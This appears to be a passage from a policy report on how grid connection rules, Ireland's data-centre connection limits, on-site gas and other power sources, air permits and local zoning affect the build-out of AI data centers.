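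The financial cost is also modest. If the $26 billion of servers and networking at a 1 GW site last five years, each idle hour wastes about $600,000. The 22 hours would cost about $13 million a year, far less than the $119 million the site would pay for PJM capacity. A data center that no longer had to pay for capacity at the peak could therefore save much more than it lost by sitting idle.

Waiting is less wasteful for a developer that has not bought its chips. If efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate of 40% a year, chips bought two years later would do about twice as much computing with the same power. A developer that had already bought its chips could install them at another site. The table therefore shows the loss at one location, which can be much larger than the company's overall loss.

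### Federal attempts to speed up connections

In the United States, the states have traditionally controlled how large customers connect to the grid, while FERC, the federal energy regulator, has controlled how power plants connect to the interstate grid. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider overseeing large customers' connections too. His proposal covered customers above 20 MW and supported joint applications for a data center and the power plant that would serve it (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*).

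FERC acted first on co-location, ordering PJM in December 2025 to create new transmission services for data centers beside power plants. One, called contract demand, lets a customer buy only as much grid service as it needs. A 1 GW data center next to an 800 MW plant, for example, could contract for 200 MW from the grid. This may avoid expensive upgrades, but if the plant failed, the data center would have to cut its demand by 800 MW or use backup power. The arrangement helps the wider grid most when the plant is new, because an existing plant that starts serving a data center has less power left for everyone else.

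The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, won FERC approval in January 2026 for a special study process for large loads and the power plants that support them. Under this process, a new plant can start supplying the grid before it finishes the normal interconnection process, as long as its output stays within the hourly demand forecast for the data center it supports. This condition limits the plant's effect on the rest of the grid and reduces the need for new lines.

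On June 18, 2026, FERC told PJM, SPP and the grid operators for the Midwest, California, New York and New England to justify their rules for large loads or change them. The six regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. FERC suggested studies of 60 to 90 days, stronger financial commitments and interim service for customers willing to use whatever power was available while the utility built upgrades. It set the threshold for large loads at 50 MW.

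FERC chose separate orders over a national rule partly to move faster. The orders do not apply to most of Texas or to utilities outside the six regions, which limits their reach in the Southeast. Wilson and Li expect them to shorten the backlogs eventually but have little immediate effect.

All six operators filed reports on power supply on July 20, according to *Summary of ISO/RTO Informational Reports on Resource Adequacy for Large Loads* (Runge and Czepiel, 2026). Their main replies were due on August 17, but they could ask for up to 90 more days if they planned to propose new rules (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). PJM asked for more time, and FERC described PJM's plans for flexible service and better studies in an August 14 order on the request (FERC, 2026). The most detailed proposals came in November.

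FERC had already rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have curtailed large loads that did not bring matching new generation. On October 9, FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). FERC had encouraged operators to offer interruptible service, so it objected to PJM's terms and legal authority rather than to flexibility in general.

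*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports that five operators had proposed changes by mid-November. Some focused on flexible demand, on customers that bring their own capacity, or on making costs clearer (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposed the biggest change to its studies. It would assess data centers and power plants together, cut the process from two years to one, and impose stricter financial requirements earlier. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027 (PJM, 2026).

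John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity customers, argues that the plan would backfire by slowing both new power plants and customer connections (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). In a combined study, a power plant's withdrawal could change the results for data centers as well as for other plants. PJM hopes that early screening and deposits will reduce withdrawals. Even if the plan saves the full year, developers would still have to wait for transformers, lines and power plants.

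### How strict a rule would have to be

A tariff like AEP Ohio's would have to become much more expensive to make a well-funded 1 GW project unaffordable. Raising the project's $30 billion cost by 10% would take charges of about $27 per kilowatt per month on top of its normal bill. Larger deposits could exclude weaker developers sooner, but total computing would fall only if stronger companies did not take over their sites or if the chips those developers would have used stayed idle.

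How much curtailment a developer can accept depends on how long it would otherwise wait for uninterrupted power. Over ten years, a site that waits two years operates for eight, so opening immediately is better unless curtailment takes more than 20% of its energy, leaving aside improvements in chips. That threshold is four times the highest rate in the Duke study. But a site that had to shut down completely during every affected hour would lose 1,848 hours, or 21% of the year, in the study's 5% case. Long training runs and services that need constant power could therefore become impractical well before curtailment reached 20% of energy.

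Rules that prevent a site from opening can cut computing much sooner. If a regulator refused to connect a data center until a matching new power plant was running, the developer could wait about five years, the time such plants have recently taken to get through the grid's connection queue. The developer would then lose far more computing than under any curtailment rate in the Duke study, unless it could build a plant faster on its own site or put the chips elsewhere.

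## Ireland's limits on new data centers

Under a December 2025 decision, a large new data center in Ireland can't draw grid power until enough new generation or storage is ready to match its demand. Ireland had already restricted new connections for four years. Amsterdam and Singapore have also limited data centers, but Ireland's yearly statistics on data center electricity use make it easier to see how quickly a connection limit works.

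### How data centers filled Dublin's grid

Data centers used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, when all the country's homes used 28%, according to the Central Statistics Office. Other customers' consumption rose by only 8% over the decade, so data centers caused most of the growth in demand. The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, attributes 85% of the growth between 2015 and 2023 to data centers in its *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025).

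Most of this demand is around the capital. *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, by the law firm Matheson, reports that 97% of Irish data centers are in Dublin. *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, a briefing by the law firm Philip Lee, says data centers use roughly half of the metered electricity in Dublin and neighboring Meath.

Dublin could take so many data centers because it already had a strong grid. *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), by EirGrid, the company that operates Ireland's transmission system, explains that the city gained several high-voltage lines in the 1970s and 1980s. Data centers later used up the spare capacity. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ found EirGrid documents that described a new substation at Castlebaggot, in west Dublin, as "exhausted by data centres before it was completed".

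The Irish grid is also small and isolated. Peak demand for the whole island is about 7.5 GW, less than that of greater London, and only direct-current cables link it to other countries. Like data centers in Texas and PJM's territory, those in Ireland switch to backup power when the voltage dips, but the sudden loss of demand is harder to absorb on a grid this small.

### The 2021 direction and the argument over a moratorium

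In direction CRU/21/124, issued on November 23, 2021, the CRU told EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the local distribution grid, to consider whether an applicant was in a constrained part of the grid, whether it could bring its own generation or storage to match its demand, and whether it could cut consumption on request. According to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the two companies could offer a connection only if it was consistent, by these criteria, with the needs of the electricity system.

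According to Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications*, the CRU had also considered either doing nothing or imposing a moratorium on new data centers. It called the criteria "the most equitable solution" and said a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy.

EirGrid's response was close to a moratorium in Dublin, where limits mattered most. In January 2022, RTÉ reported that EirGrid would not connect new data centers there for the foreseeable future and would consider applications elsewhere case by case. Business Post's *IDA ‘helping companies to expand’ data centres in Dublin region* gave 2028 as the earliest date for new connections in Dublin. Projects already in the pipeline could go ahead.

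William Fry's lawyers therefore describe the result as a de facto moratorium, and DLA Piper (2026) says grid operators made few new offers before the 2025 decision. The contract totals support both accounts. In 2021, EirGrid had agreed to connect about 1,800 MW of data centers and had applications for another 2,000 MW, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. By May 2026, four and a half years later, the contracted total was about 2,000 MW. Even if the whole increase went to those applicants, they had contracts for only about a tenth of the capacity they wanted.

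### What the 2025 decision requires

The CRU replaced the direction with decision CRU/2025236 on December 12, 2025. The decision applies to new applications from data centers whose maximum import capacity (the most power they may draw from the grid) is at least 1 MVA, or about 1 MW. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) explains how EirGrid applies it.

A data center of 10 MVA or more must supply new generation or storage that can cover its full import capacity. The developer can build this itself or contract with another company to provide it. The plant must be on the same site or the same local network, and the grid operator must be able to call on it. The plant also needs its own connection and meter, and it must sell into the wholesale market, so its output helps the whole system. Data centers between 1 and 10 MVA can instead generate power behind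 their own meters.

Like PJM, the CRU counts only part of a power plant's capacity. In its example, a 30 MVA data center needs about 34.8 MW of generation before any credit for renewables. At the same ratio, a 100 MVA site would need 116 MW. The data center can't open or increase its demand until enough of this generation is available.

In return, the data center is exempt from mandatory demand curtailment, under which ESB Networks can order large customers to cut their electricity use in an emergency. Ireland therefore asks data centers to provide a power plant, whereas under American proposals for flexible connections they would accept interruptions.

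The second main requirement is that within six years of opening, the data center must match at least 80% of its annual consumption with output from new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland. Projects that receive support under existing public schemes don't count. EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026) calculates that a 100 MW data center running around the clock would need 200 MW of wind or 400 MW of solar, assuming the grid can use all of the output. If 7% of the solar power went unused, 400 MW would cover only 74% of consumption, and the developer would need another 30 MW.

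Data centers must report their progress every year. EirGrid first tests compliance in the seventh year. If a site falls short, EirGrid can cut its import capacity or end its connection agreement. The grid operators report to the CRU twice a year on how the policy is working.

EirGrid and ESB Networks also have the final say on whether a site can connect, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). The law firm Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) notes that they must give objective reasons for a refusal. EirGrid treats a location as constrained if connecting the data center would require new grid infrastructure. An overload of more than 1 MW on a single piece of equipment is enough to make a location constrained, and EirGrid then terminates the application.

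A large new data center must provide a generator, but EirGrid can't connect more generators to Dublin's 110 kV and 220 kV networks until it has built more 400 kV lines. When a short circuit occurs, nearby generators feed current into it, and circuit breakers must be strong enough to interrupt the flow. Dublin already has too much of this fault current. EirGrid therefore considers greater Dublin "fully constrained", and the new policy offers almost no way to connect a large data center there, though nearly all Irish data centers are in the area.

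EirGrid estimates that three areas elsewhere, Galway, Limerick and Cork, could each take 50 to 100 MW, or 150 to 300 MW in total, but realistically only from the mid-2030s because other work is planned at the substations. A survey of developers found interest in another 6 GW. The available capacity would cover at most 5% of that, though the 6 GW may include speculative projects, as in Texas.

The government wants to accommodate more large electricity users by planning sites for them near renewable generation. Its *Large Energy User Action Plan*, published in January 2026, proposes these sites, called "green energy parks", mainly from 2030 onward.

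### Applications and court cases since the decision

The new policy is too recent to have produced many connections. EirGrid published its detailed application process on May 20, 2026. It expects to take about seven and a half months to make a connection offer if the associated power plants already have theirs, and up to 18 months if they don't. A developer that applied as soon as the rules came out would normally wait until January 2027 for an offer, and would then still have to build.

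The policy may also change. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth are challenging it in the High Court, which let their case proceed in April 2026. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) argues that the policy breaches Irish and European law and would lock the country into fossil gas for years. The hearing began in November, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026) reports that the CRU's lawyers denied that it had breached climate law and said that its main role is to protect security of supply.

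Sinn Féin politician Lynn Boylan wants the CRU to withdraw the policy and start again. In *Supreme Court ruling leaves CRU data centre policy legally untenable*, she argues that the regulator could refuse data centers that don't fit Ireland's climate obligations. A ruling against the CRU could therefore lead to tighter limits, or to another period in which developers don't know what they must do to connect. EirGrid warns that anyone who applies before the case ends does so at their own risk.

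Planning disputes can delay data centers by years. Art Data Centres wants to build six data halls outside Ennis, in the west of Ireland, for €1.6 billion (*High Court green light for €1.6bn Ennis data centre*, The Irish Times, 2026). The planning authority approved the project in 2024, but legal challenges lasted until the Supreme Court rejected an application to appeal in October 2026 (*Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis*, published in 2026 by The Irish Times).

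### Why demand kept growing

The 2021 direction left existing contracts in place, including many for data centers that were not yet running. Ireland had about 900 MW of data center capacity at the time and another 255 MW under construction, according to Capacity's *Regulator puts the brakes on Ireland’s 23bn data centre market*. EirGrid's contracts covered 1,800 MW, so developers could roughly double the sector's capacity without another connection offer.

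The CSO's figures show what happened next. The last column converts each year's consumption into average power.

| Year | Data center consumption (GWh) | Increase on previous year (GWh) | Growth | Share of national total | Average power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,490 | 308 | 14% | 9% | 284 |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 22% | 11% | 345 |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 32% | 14% | 458 |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 31% | 18% | 602 |
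| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 20% | 21% | 724 |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 10% | 22% | 794 |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 10% | 23% | 875 |

Data centers' electricity consumption rose by 91% from 2021 to 2025. The largest annual increase came in 2022, the first full year of the restrictions. Growth did not clearly slow until 2024, more than two years after the direction, and data centers still added more demand in 2025 than in 2020.

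The direction may not have caused the slowdown. Data centers drew an average of 875 MW in 2025, less than half of what their contracts allowed, so the sector as a whole had not run out of contracted capacity. Cloud companies may have been filling their buildings more slowly, or developers may have had trouble building on sites with contracts. Individual companies without spare capacity could still have been unable to expand.

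By a rough calculation, the old contracts could keep demand rising until about 2032, more than a decade after the direction. If data centers eventually use 70% of their contracted power, the share PJM generally assumes in its forecasts, 2,000 MW of contracts would support about 12.3 TWh of consumption a year, 4.6 TWh more than in 2025. At the 2025 rate of increase, consumption would take almost seven years to reach that level.

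EirGrid expects growth to continue even longer. According to the CRU, it forecasts that existing contracts alone will bring data centers' consumption to 14.6 TWh, or 31% of national demand, in 2034. The forecast may be too high, since it puts 2025 consumption at 9.4 TWh and the CSO measured 7.7 TWh. But both calculations suggest that most of the effect of Ireland's connection limit is still to come.

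### Gas connections and projects that moved

Some developers looked to avoid the electricity grid with "islanded" data centers, which have no grid connection and run mainly on their own gas-fired generators, supplied by the national gas network. Government policy opposes such sites, but the energy regulator, the CRU, has had little power to stop them. Arthur Cox's *Data centres* reports that the regulator found no sufficient legal basis in climate or gas law for restricting their gas connections. The 2025 decision repeated the policy but added no new rules for gas.

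Gas supply could also become a limit. The CRU found that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as six large power plants or 2.6 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). Some of that gas may go to data centers on the grid rather than islanded ones, because grid-connected sites may also use gas plants to meet the new generation requirement. The CRU warned that supplies could fall short in extreme cold. Data centers will be able to buy cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions.

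Other developers looked outside Dublin. A US company chose County Mayo, on the west coast, because of the capital's electricity constraints, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). It lost its planning permission in September 2026 over climate concerns. Data centers outside Dublin would also "very likely create a constrained region wherever they seek to connect", according to an official paper reported on by The Irish Times (2026).

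There is less evidence that investment left the country. In October 2026, an industry lobbyist said connection delays were deterring developers (The Irish Times, *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*, 2026). Lobbyists have a reason to say so, and a deterred developer might build abroad or not at all. Cloud companies plan across many countries at once, so it is hard to link a data center in Spain, for example, to a refusal in Dublin. The 6 GW of interest suggests that many developers would still build in Ireland if they could.

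### Cloud computing and frontier AI

Data Centre Review's *Data centres consumed 23% of Ireland’s electricity in 2025* (2026) attributes the growth in Irish demand to large cloud companies and to operators that rent out space for other companies' servers (colocation). Few of these buildings are likely to resemble the campuses where companies train the most advanced models. All of Ireland's data centers together averaged 875 MW in 2025, including cooling, while the computing equipment at Colossus 2 alone can draw 1,246 MW.

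A gigawatt campus would be a poor fit for Ireland even without the restrictions. It would add more than 13% to the island's peak demand, and EirGrid warns that the rapidly changing demand of AI data centers could destabilize the grid. The Irish figures therefore can't show how much frontier computing a connection limit would prevent. Frontier developers might also avoid such a limit more easily than cloud companies, since they care less about being close to users.

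Ireland is more informative about timing. The Irish direction allowed projects that already had contracts to continue. If regulators elsewhere also stopped new contracts but honored the old ones, data centers could keep growing for years in places like AEP Ohio's service area, where the utility has contracts for far more data center capacity than its recent peak demand. The lag might be shorter than in Ireland, because AI companies build quickly and have strong reasons to fill their sites. But to reduce computing within a year or two, regulators would probably have to stop projects that already had contracts.

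## Generating power on site

Large new data centers in Ireland must provide generation, but many US developers choose to build power plants because they can get a plant running before the utility can connect them. Some of these sites have no grid connection. Others rely on the plant until grid power arrives and then keep it as backup, as xAI did at its first Memphis data center.

### How much capacity is running

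In November 2026, US data centers had 4.9 GW of on-site gas capacity operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Cleanview figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Developers had announced more than 115 GW in total, so about 4% was operating. BloombergNEF counts 165 GW of proposals in the United States, but this is not a forecast of construction, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

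The operating total has grown faster than expected. In *Bypassing the Grid*, published in mid-2026, Cleanview's chief executive, Thomas, counted about 2 GW in operation, three-quarters of it xAI's, and expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year. Better tracking may explain part of the increase, because Cleanview has since found at least one large plant that started up with little publicity. The construction figure is less certain. Thomas counted 1.1 GW under construction in the same report. In October 2026, he wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that the amount had roughly quadrupled, which would make it between 4 and 5 GW. The 15.8 GW figure probably reflects a broader definition.

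Plant capacity is also larger than the computing capacity it can support, because a site needs spare generators and power for cooling. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI infrastructure, expects on-site plants to support about 3 GW of computing equipment by the end of 2026 (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). That is still more than twice as much as at Colossus 2.

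### Choosing a power source

The table compares the main options. The lead times for gas plants and fuel cells come from the energy data firm Enverus, and those for solar and nuclear from Orrerie's *The Power Bill*. Companies rarely publish the cost of their on-site power, so most of the cost figures are rough calculations.

| Source | Lead time | Cost per MWh | Main approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
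| Small gas turbines or gas engines | 18–24 months | $108–126, before maintenance | Air permit |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | Up to 80 months | Lower fuel cost than small turbines | Air permit |
| Fuel cells | 18–24 months | Up to $119, possibly without gas | Air permit, usually a simpler one |
| Solar with batteries | 1–3 years | $80–120, before backup | Land use |
| Existing nuclear plant | Months to sign a contract | Rarely public | Co-location review if on the same site |
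| Restarted nuclear plant | 2–4 years | $29, before fuel and staff | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

The most efficient gas plants use turbines of about 400 MW and capture their waste heat to drive a second, steam-powered turbine. Few data center developers are willing to wait for one, so they buy smaller turbines, many derived from jet engines, which are less efficient but quicker to install. When a utility told Vantage Data Centers that it could not connect a site in Virginia for many years, the company trucked in eight small turbines, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The turbines have run around the clock since September 2025, a few hundred feet from some residents' homes.

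Gas engines work like truck engines and produce between 0.5 and 20 MW each, so a large campus needs hundreds. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500. Utilities buy few gas engines, which leaves more for data centers. Losing one engine hardly matters, but hundreds need a lot of maintenance. One Caterpillar model requires its first major service after 20,000 hours, or about two and a half years.

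The cost estimate for turbines and engines uses Holbrook and colleagues' figure of roughly $5 billion for an off-grid power plant serving 1 GW of computing equipment. At 10% interest, repaying that over ten years costs $93 per MWh for a steady 1 GW load, or $75 over 15 years. Fuel adds about $33 per MWh if gas costs $4 per thousand cubic feet. This assumes the plant uses as much gas per MWh as a Texas campus that contracted for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough to run about 750 MW of engines.

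Fuel cells convert gas to electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they produce far less air pollution. Bloom Energy makes nearly all the fuel cells that data centers have ordered. Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, agreed in May 2026 to pay Bloom up to $2.6 billion over ten years for about 250 MW of guaranteed power. That comes to $119 per MWh, or closer to $150 if Nebius has to buy the gas separately. Bloom can make only about 1 GW of fuel cells a year and plans to double that by the end of 2026, so a single multi-gigawatt campus could take more than a year of its output.

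Solar power with batteries needs no fuel and no air permit for combustion. In Sparks, Nevada, Crusoe and Redwood Materials run a small data center on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. A 1 GW site would need about 4 GW of panels if they averaged 25% of their peak output, and about 14 GWh of batteries to get through a 14-hour night. If the batteries cost $200 per kWh and were paid off over 15 years at 10% interest, they would add $42 per MWh to Orrerie's figure of $38 to $78 for solar alone. Getting through several cloudy days in a row would require more batteries or a gas plant.

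Nuclear contracts are mostly a longer-term option. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* describes companies signing contracts with operating or soon-to-restart plants while investing in small reactors for later. A contract with an existing plant does not by itself avoid the wait for a grid connection, because the power normally still travels over the grid. The exception is a data center beside the plant, which falls under the co-location rules. Restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island costs about $1.6 billion for 835 MW, which is cheap per MWh, but few closed reactors are fit to restart. Meta has signed several nuclear deals, including one for new reactors that could open around 2030. Meanwhile, it is relying on 400 MW of new gas plants to help power its Prometheus campus in Ohio.

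A site without a grid connection has to ensure its own power is reliable. The average US grid is available about 99.93% of the time, which means about six hours of outages a year. Off-grid projects typically plan for 99.9% to 99% availability, or 9 to 88 hours of outages a year. Even that level requires spare equipment. Enverus expects the on-site plants that industrial facilities add by 2030 to have 24% more capacity than the demand they serve.

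AI chips make this harder because their power use changes abruptly. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wore out turbine shafts, so the company installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. A site that relies on solar panels, batteries or fuel cells can also have too little fault current to trip its circuit breakers during a short circuit, whereas Dublin's grid has too much. Such a site needs extra equipment to make up the difference.

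### Why companies pay more for early power

A load of 1 GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh. At Epoch AI's prices, a 1 GW site costs roughly $30 billion, of which $20.5 billion is for servers and networking and $9.5 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. If the servers and networking last five years and the rest lasts 15, the site costs $4.7 billion a year before financing.

| Electricity price per MWh | Electricity per year | Share of yearly cost of power, chips and buildings |
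|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.44 billion | 8% |
| $100 | $0.88 billion | 16% |
| $200 | $1.75 billion | 27% |

Quadrupling the price of electricity from $50 to $200 raises the total cost by only about 25%. Including financing costs would make the percentage increase even smaller, because most of the money goes on chips.

A delay can cost much more. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per MW a year. At that price, a site drawing 1 GW, with about 790 MW of computing equipment, would earn $9.2 billion a year. After paying for chips, buildings and electricity at $100 per MWh, it would have about $3.5 billion left for financing, staff and profit. Opening two years early would bring in about $7 billion after those costs, enough to pay an extra $50 per MWh for electricity for 16 years.

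Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a company selling access to its own models can earn up to $100 billion per GW a year. Revenue at that rate would repay a $5 billion power plant in under three weeks. But the estimate applies only to computing that serves paying customers, not to training and experiments, which earn nothing directly.

### Whether power limits American AI

Ho and his colleagues at Epoch AI argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. They are right only if AI companies can afford expensive power, find enough equipment and fuel to produce it, and get permission to run the plants. Given the prices above, the largest companies can almost certainly afford it.

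Others see power as the main obstacle. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports a similar warning from Goldman Sachs about the grid. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the country has enough electricity but can't deliver it where data centers need it. If delivery is the problem, on-site plants address it, because they need few new transmission lines.

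The turbine backlog is the most obvious obstacle. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, had 116 GW of gas turbine orders and reservations in July 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Even at the production rate of 20 GW a year it expected to reach in the third quarter, the company would need almost six years to fill them. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova's new orders are now due for delivery in 2031, and that Siemens Energy has orders for another 69 GW.

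In 2026, data center developers mostly got around this by buying other equipment. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter. Twenty-two manufacturers have won data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. Crusoe ordered $1.25 billion of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer that had never sold a power plant. Developers can also buy another buyer's place in a turbine maker's queue. One such deal cost 46% more than the original price, including all expenses.

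Firm orders do not guarantee working plants. Some buyers have no site for their turbines, and on-site plants need many of the same transformers, switchgear and electricians as the data centers they serve. The turbine backlog has also made on-site power more expensive and less efficient, but operating capacity has still grown.

Gas pipelines are a more serious obstacle, though mainly outside Texas. In Texas, a developer can build a pipeline within the state without federal approval of the route, although it may still need permits for water crossings and landowners' consent. Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI campus in New Mexico, depends on a pipeline that needs FERC's approval. The pipeline was supposed to open on August 15, 2026, but still had no approved route by then. Its builder now aims for February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and enough for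 the campus's full 2.45 GW only in mid-2028.

Higher gas prices would hurt households more than AI companies. If gas doubled to $8 per thousand cubic feet, a 1 GW site would pay about $290 million more a year, or roughly 5% of its yearly costs. About 60% of US homes use gas for heating or cooking, and on-site plants could push up their bills. The on-site plants now operating and under construction would use about 4 billion cubic feet a day at full output. Companies that export liquefied natural gas plan to add capacity for another 13.9 billion between 2025 and 2029, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, so for now exports are likely to push prices up more than on-site plants. But if developers built every on-site plant they have announced, data centers would need about 23 billion cubic feet a day.

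It is much less clear whether on-site power can keep up with AI's growth in the longer run. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a projection that US AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. At that pace, they would reach 500 GW in 2035 and need more electricity than all US customers buy today. At Enverus's ratio of spare capacity, the on-site plants already operating or under construction could serve about 17 GW, or a little over a third of the growth to 2030. Enverus expects on-site power to supply about 36% of the US data center capacity added between 2026 and 2030.

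On-site generation has kept the grid from firmly limiting the leading companies, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion for the next few years. But most new data centers will still need the grid, and nothing built so far suggests that gas plants could support another tenfold increase after 2030.

### How air permits work

US air permits depend on how much a plant could emit if it ran at full power all year. For gas plants, the main pollutants are nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, and carbon monoxide. The type of plant most data centers build faces a full federal review if it could emit 250 tons a year of either. The developer must then install the best available pollution controls, model the plant's effect on local air and hold a public comment period. By law, regulators have a year to decide once they have a complete application.

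Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even a fairly clean plant, emitting 0.1 grams of NOx per kWh, would exceed this limit at about 259 MW. A 1 GW plant with the same emission rate would emit almost four times the limit. The rules are stricter where the air is already polluted. In Dallas and Houston, the limit is 25 tons, which such a plant would reach at about 26 MW.

Some developers try to stay below the limit by agreeing to run their equipment less. Project Jupiter's developer originally planned two separate turbine plants, each with a cap just under 250 tons. One could have emitted 521 tons without restrictions, and the developer requested a cap of 248.9 tons for it. State officials considered that too close to the limit to enforce, and the developer reduced both caps to 245 tons. After about 7,000 public comments and the promise of a hearing, it abandoned the turbines in April 2026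 and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 92% less NOx. The New Mexico Supreme Court still suspended the new permit proceedings in August.

In New Jersey, seven of the nine stages of Nebius's contract with Microsoft depended on an on-site gas plant that was meant to start in 2026. Nebius had trouble getting an air permit for the plant's engines and also switched to fuel cells. In Texas, a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant received its permit in 26 days for a $900 fee. Differences like these help explain why Texas has more announced on-site capacity than any other state.

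### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed some gas turbines without an air permit at its first Memphis data center. Shelby County, the local authority, later permitted turbines at the site. For its second campus, Colossus 2, xAI put the data center in Memphis and the power plant nearby in Southaven, Mississippi. The plant is on the site of an old power station that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. Its turbines therefore needed approval from Mississippi instead of Shelby County.

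Mississippi allowed the turbines to run without an air permit for up to a year as temporary equipment. xAI installed 27 between August and December 2025, according to the civil rights organization NAACP, which sued in April 2026. Jones (2026) explains in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* that the NAACP argues xAI needed permits before it built or ran the turbines and should have fitted the best available pollution controls. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports alleged emissions of more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year, 20 times the threshold for a full federal review, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

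The dispute is partly about whether a turbine on a trailer counts as a mobile source of pollution, like a vehicle, or as a power plant. Federal rules exempt some portable engines that stay at a site for less than a year, but the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026 that the exemption does not cover large turbines. Mississippi relied on its own rule. In March 2026, before the NAACP sued, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

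The Trump administration asked to join the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's turbines and have it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30, she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's clean air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The finding weakens one of xAI's main defenses, but she has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, saying the US military relies on Grok, the company's AI model, for targeting.

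The case has not noticeably slowed Colossus 2. By the time of the October rulings, the site had been drawing more than 1 GW for at least four months. The NAACP wants the court to shut down the Southaven plant, which could still take much of the campus offline. But the March permit may protect the permanent turbines even if the court finds the temporary ones were illegal. A fine would have to be very large to outweigh what xAI gained by starting early.

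Air pollution law has therefore slowed companies most where regulators required a permit before the plant could run. That requirement and local opposition led Project Jupiter's developers to abandon their original design, and have probably delayed the opening planned for 2027. Mississippi let xAI start generating power before it had a permit, and residents had to go to court to challenge turbines that were already powering the data center.

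## Zoning, moratoriums and ballot measures

A data center needs local approval to use its land even if it generates all its own power. That decision is often made by elected officials who live nearby, and in many places residents can overrule them. This makes local government one of the easiest places to stop a project.

### How a local government can refuse

Officials have the least power to refuse a data center when zoning allows it "by right". Planning staff check the design against written standards, such as maximum height and distance from homes, and must approve a project that meets them. Many places instead require a special permit, often called a conditional use permit. A board holds a public hearing and can turn the project down or attach conditions, such as a noise limit at the property line, a cap on water use or fixed hours for testing generators. Officials have the most power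 to refuse when the land must be rezoned.

A project can also fail without a formal refusal. Natelli Investments applied for annexation and rezoning to build a 250 MW campus of six buildings on about 190 acres in Wake County, North Carolina. Residents protested about water, air pollution and costs. Natelli withdrew both applications in early 2026 and blamed changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*).

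Officials can stop every project at once with a moratorium, usually while they write new rules. A moratorium in Edmond, Oklahoma, bars the city from accepting rezoning or building permit applications for data centers until June 30, 2027, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

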